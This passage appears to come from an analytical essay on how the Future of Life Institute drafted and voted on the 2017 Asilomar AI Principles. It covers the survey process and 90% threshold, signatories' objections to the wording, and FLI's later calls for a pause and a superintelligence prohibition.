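FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a sequel. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists a two-day workshop followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference, again under the FrieNDA. This time the organizers sought out disagreement by surveying participants about long-term goals and holding panels on the questions that divided them most, starting with "Should we build superintelligence?". The panel at Asilomar had discussed what would happen, and what people would like to happen, if researchers succeeded in building human-level AI. The sequel also had more speakers from China, including two from the technology company Tencent.

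In March 2023, as Blue and Hogan recount, FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and quoted one of the Asilomar principles in support. It later went further by organizing a statement against developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported on 22 October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement called for a prohibition until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the newsletter appeared.

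Some of the signatories had been at Asilomar. SpaceDaily named Russell and Bengio, and FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), named the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. We can't tell from a few names what the other participants had come to think, because people decline to sign open letters for many reasons.

The change in FLI's own position is clearer. The last of the 2017 principles allowed the development of superintelligence, provided it served widely shared ideals and benefited all humanity. A person could support both that principle and the 2025 statement, but the statement added safety and public consent as conditions for development.

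By 2026, FLI had also changed its allies. In 2017, technology companies had helped it draft principles, one of which asked the teams building AI to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) announced a new set that March, with conservative, progressive and civil society groups as FLI's partners, and presented the principles as part of a backlash against "Silicon Valley overreach". For a meeting in New Orleans that January, described in Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), FLI had written a preamble accusing companies of a "race to replace" people.

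## How were the principles prepared and voted on?

The 2017 principles began mostly as recommendations in other people's documents. FLI merged these recommendations into a list for the participants to revise and vote on.

### The first list

Tegmark's endnotes name some of the documents, including *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published in September 2016, and two White House reports, one on the future of AI and one on AI and jobs. He also cites a road map for American robotics and the first version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Lucas Perry read everything the team had found and extracted the opinions, a task Tegmark calls "heroic".

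Aguirre began turning these extracts into a single list, and the team finished it in a series of long conference calls. They grouped similar opinions and cut "redundant bureaucratic verbiage". They also added some influential opinions that people had expressed only informally, in talks and elsewhere, and had to judge which of these were influential enough to include. FLI does not appear to have published the first list or the origin of each principle, so readers can compare the final text with the Stanford or IEEE reports but can't tell which principles came from talks.

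Patrick Lin told Conn that he signed the principles because FLI had produced "something like a meta-analysis" of the existing proposals rather than another competing set. The term describes FLI's aim well but overstates the rigor of its method. In medicine, researchers conducting a meta-analysis state their rules for choosing and combining studies so that others can check the result. FLI's team relied on its own judgment about which opinions were similar and which words were redundant.

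The IEEE report came out on 13 December. Unless the team had seen a draft, it had about three weeks to read the report, merge it with the other material, collect the participants' comments and revise the list.

### Comments before the meeting

Tegmark admits that the first list still contained plenty of ambiguity and contradiction. The month before the conference, FLI sent it to the participants and asked for opinions, better wordings and new principles. FLI calls this an extensive survey, and both FLI and Tegmark say the replies led to a "significantly revised" list. Neither says how many people replied or gives an example of a change that resulted.

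### The discussions at Asilomar

At the conference, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most, so many people probably argued over only a few principles before voting on all of them. Conn's timetable lists the breakout sessions after lunch, but two participants remember discussing the principles at lunchtime, so the groups may have started during lunch.

One of the two, Bart Selman, recalled in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017) that most of the principles sounded fine to his group, which modified a few. The other, Scott Alexander, compared notes with friends at other tables. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that some people rolled their eyes at the project while others got "really emotionally invested in it". His girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Her remark is secondhand and partly a joke, but Tegmark also calls the discussions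 "sometimes contentious".

Alexander's own table was calmer. He credits the moderator, who explained the moral ideas behind each suggestion, encouraged debate and then led the group to what seemed in hindsight "the obviously correct answer". His account suggests that a skilled moderator could have a good deal of influence over the wording a group sent back.

The groups produced detailed comments, several new principles and, in some cases, competing versions of the same principle. Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark compiled all this during lunch and late at night. The timetable has no slot for a vote. The organizers passed around a signature sheet before people left on Sunday, so if the groups used both afternoons, the organizers had less than a day to compile the results, survey everyone and count the answers.

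### The final survey

FLI asked all the participants how much they supported each version of each principle. The method seems to have resembled approval voting, in which people can support as many options as they like, so rival wordings of an idea did not have to split the vote. FLI has not explained how it chose between two versions if both were popular.

A principle stayed on the list only if at least 90% of participants agreed with it. Some got more than 97%. Tegmark writes that this level of consensus "allowed us to set a high bar", which suggests that the team chose the 90% threshold after seeing the results. The organizers could then have set the threshold to keep principles they liked, but there is no sign that they did, and Tegmark says that some of his own favorites were dropped.

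One of these, "Consciousness caution", began with the same words as "Capability Caution", the principle on the final list that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The rejected principle was that they should avoid strong assumptions about whether advanced AI "would possess or require consciousness or feelings". It went through many drafts, and in the last one FLI replaced the controversial word "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it still got only 88%.

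If 150 people voted, a principle would have needed 135 votes. "Consciousness caution", with 88% support, would have received 132 and failed by three votes. A principle with more than 97% support would have received at least 146.

### What 90% support means

Participants judged each principle separately, so the 90% figure applies to each one and not to the list as a whole. With 150 voters, a principle could pass even if 15 people did not support it. If every principle had 15 holdouts, the number of voters who accepted all 23 could have been as high as 135, if the same people held out every time, or as low as zero, if the holdouts on ten of the principles were all different people.

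The true figure must lie between these extremes. If every principle had exactly 90% support and people's views on each were independent, about 9% (0.9^23) would have accepted all 23. At 97% support for each, about half would have. The actual share was probably well above 9%, because some principles had much more support than the rule required and people who like one statement of this kind tend to like others.

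It's also unclear whether FLI meant 90% of everyone at the conference or 90% of those who answered the survey. In the second case, if about 160 people attended and 120 filled in the survey, a principle could have passed with 108 votes, roughly two-thirds of attendees.

FLI does not appear to have released the number of voters, the questionnaire or the full results. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, a page that gathers follow-up material, links to 15 interviews and to articles on individual principles but not to the survey. The only precise figure is Tegmark's 88%, for a principle that failed. Nobody outside FLI can tell which principles were the most popular or which only just passed. Confidentiality is a poor reason for withholding the totals, because they would not have revealed how any individual voted.

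The best evidence of support for the whole list is the sign-up sheet that FLI passed around the auditorium. Tegmark writes that the high threshold let "most of the participants" feel comfortable endorsing all the principles, but he doesn't say how many signed.

Some signatories did not agree with every word. In Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), Bengio said that he wanted to send a message "even if I didn't agree with all the wordings". He questioned the word "assured" in the value alignment principle, which asks designers to ensure that the goals and behavior of highly autonomous AI systems "can be assured to align with human values". He thought the word was too strong, since perfect alignment might be impossible, and would have preferred a promise to do one's best.

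Toby Walsh objected to a different word in the same principle, "highly". He told Conn in *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017) that he would remove it because even a simple autonomous system should follow human values. Francesca Rossi told the Future of Life Institute that she wanted the principle to cover systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to them. Both signed the principle as it stood, as did Bengio, who wanted a weaker promise.

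### The charge of blandness

Alexander thought most of the draft principles were "generic platitudes", such as the belief that everybody should benefit from AI. He found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them, and it reminded him of sensory deprivation experiments, in which people with too little to see or hear begin to hallucinate.

The voting rule may have made the problem worse. A principle failed if more than a tenth of the voters did not support it, so a vague wording might pass where a more specific one would fail. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who attended, said in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017) that the principles had to be general enough for people to agree on them but specific enough that they were "not just completely empty".

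Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound as uncontroversial as praise for peace, love and motherhood. But he argues that many have "real teeth", which is easiest to see by looking for statements that contradict them. Saying that superintelligence is impossible violates "Capability Caution". Saying that research on reducing existential risk from AI is a total waste violates the principle on risks, which calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

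The first example works because some AI researchers did dismiss superintelligence. The second is weaker, because a person who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept the principle and still consider the research a waste of money. Dan Weld came close to this position in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He endorsed the principle on risks, asking "How could I disagree?", and then said that he didn't think people should spend very much time worrying about existential risk from AI. Lin had a different problem with "commensurate". He told Conn that if a disaster is bad enough, multiplying its harm by even a minute probability gives an enormous number, which could mislead people about how much to spend on preventing it.

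Tegmark's test is also of little help with several other principles. One is that AI systems should be safe throughout their operational lifetime. Greene called it "kind of a no-brainer" because nobody argues that they should be safe for only part of that time, but he still thought it worth saying.

Greene had a better defense of the list. Most people were happy to say that powerful AI should serve the common good while they didn't know which company or country would build it first, but whoever built it might feel differently. Greene therefore thought it useful to establish the expectation early, before anyone had a strong selfish reason to reject it. On this view, a principle that nearly everyone found obvious in 2017 could still be valuable later, if people remember it and hold whoever builds the AI first to it.

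Anthony Aguirre also defended some of the vagueness. When Gizmodo asked him about the call for "beneficial intelligence", he said he hoped people would interpret it in many ways. He wanted developers to think about the effects of their tools as well as making them "better, stronger, and faster". The vagueness is reasonable for a first statement of aims, but it leaves the hard decisions to whoever applies the principles, which was part of Hibbard's reason for refusing to sign.

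### Other objections to the wording

Weld was "a little bit torn" about signing. He had doubts about the wording of many principles and found the list unsatisfying because the principles weren't ranked by importance. He still signed because he thought the spirit was right and it was important to move forward.

Other signatories did not share his worry that "Capability Caution" hinted at an imminent danger from superhuman AI. Selman told Conn that the principle was reasonable because nobody should assume either that AI would reach superhuman levels or that it would not. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went further than the principle, telling the Future of Life Institute that researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. The principle's appeal to people with quite different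 views about the danger probably helped it pass.

Weld also complained that the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons had no "operational form", because a race takes at least two sides and each can blame the other while improving its own weapons. He added that many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides, so applying them only to AI implied that AI was a much bigger concern.

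Walsh made a similar point about the principle that advanced AI could profoundly change life on Earth, which he thought would also fit the steam engine. He would have preferred fewer, more general principles, because they would be more likely to still be useful in fifty or a hundred years. He compared the list to the US Constitution, which Americans have amended many times. But Gizmodo pointed out that FLI had made no provision for updating or enforcing the principles.

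Lin's more basic objection was that people working on AI lacked a cohesive identity, which made it "much more difficult" to set standards for them at all. He also noticed that participants talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but said little about what those values were.

He still thought the attempt was worthwhile. He told Gizmodo that the alternative was to let a market focused mostly on efficiency and profit shape AI. He also believed that norms could influence people without the force of law, and gave the example of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, still followed. The comparison is imperfect because many governments supported the landmine norm through a treaty, while the Asilomar principles had only the support of their signatories.

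### The revised post

The Future of Life Institute has revised its post of 18 January 2017 about the process, as its newsletter of 2 February shows. The newsletter quotes two passages that are no longer in the post. In one, the organizers called the conference "extraordinarily inspiring" and wrote of a "palpable sense of shared mission". In the other, they hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals".

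The current version keeps part of the first passage, in a line about the responsibility and opportunity to shape AI "for the best", and replaces the second with the later claim about the principles' influence. The post has no edit notice, and FLI does not appear to have kept the original on its site. An archived copy from January or February 2017 would show what else has changed.

The revision probably didn't change the account of the vote. Tegmark's book, published the same year, describes the same steps in the same order. Gizmodo also reported the 90% rule when 880 AI and robotics researchers had signed, before the number passed the thousand that Tegmark mentions.
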